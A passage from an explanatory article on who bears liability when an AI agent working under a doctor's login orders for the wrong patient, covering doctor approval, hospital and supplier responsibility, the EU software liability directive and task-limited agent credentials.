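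When an agent works under a doctor's login, its orders appear in the record as the doctor's. Attributing an order to the doctor is fair if the doctor started the agent from the wrong chart, or approved the order on a screen that clearly showed the wrong name. It is much less fair if the agent worked through a list overnight and the doctor saw nothing until morning. The hospital had more power than the doctor to prevent the error, because it gave the agent the login, decided which actions needed approval and chose whether to check identifiers in code.

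Responsibility is hardest to assign when a doctor approved the agent's order. The hospital can argue that the doctor took responsibility by clicking "approve". But if the screen showed only the chart the agent had picked, the doctor had no way to see the mistake, and reviewers miss many errors even when the errors are visible. Courts will have to decide how much responsibility a doctor takes on by approving an order this way.

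The supplier may share the blame if its search tool failed to show a second Maria Garcia or if an update made the agent check identities less thoroughly. In practice the contract may decide this, since suppliers often limit what they will pay. European patients will soon have a clearer route to compensation, because a 2024 directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers injury and some other losses. The liability of a hospital that only used the software would still depend on each country's own law.

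Separate accounts for agents would make all these disputes easier to resolve. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. His company sells access control, but such credentials would also help anyone who has to establish afterwards whether a doctor or an agent chose the patient.
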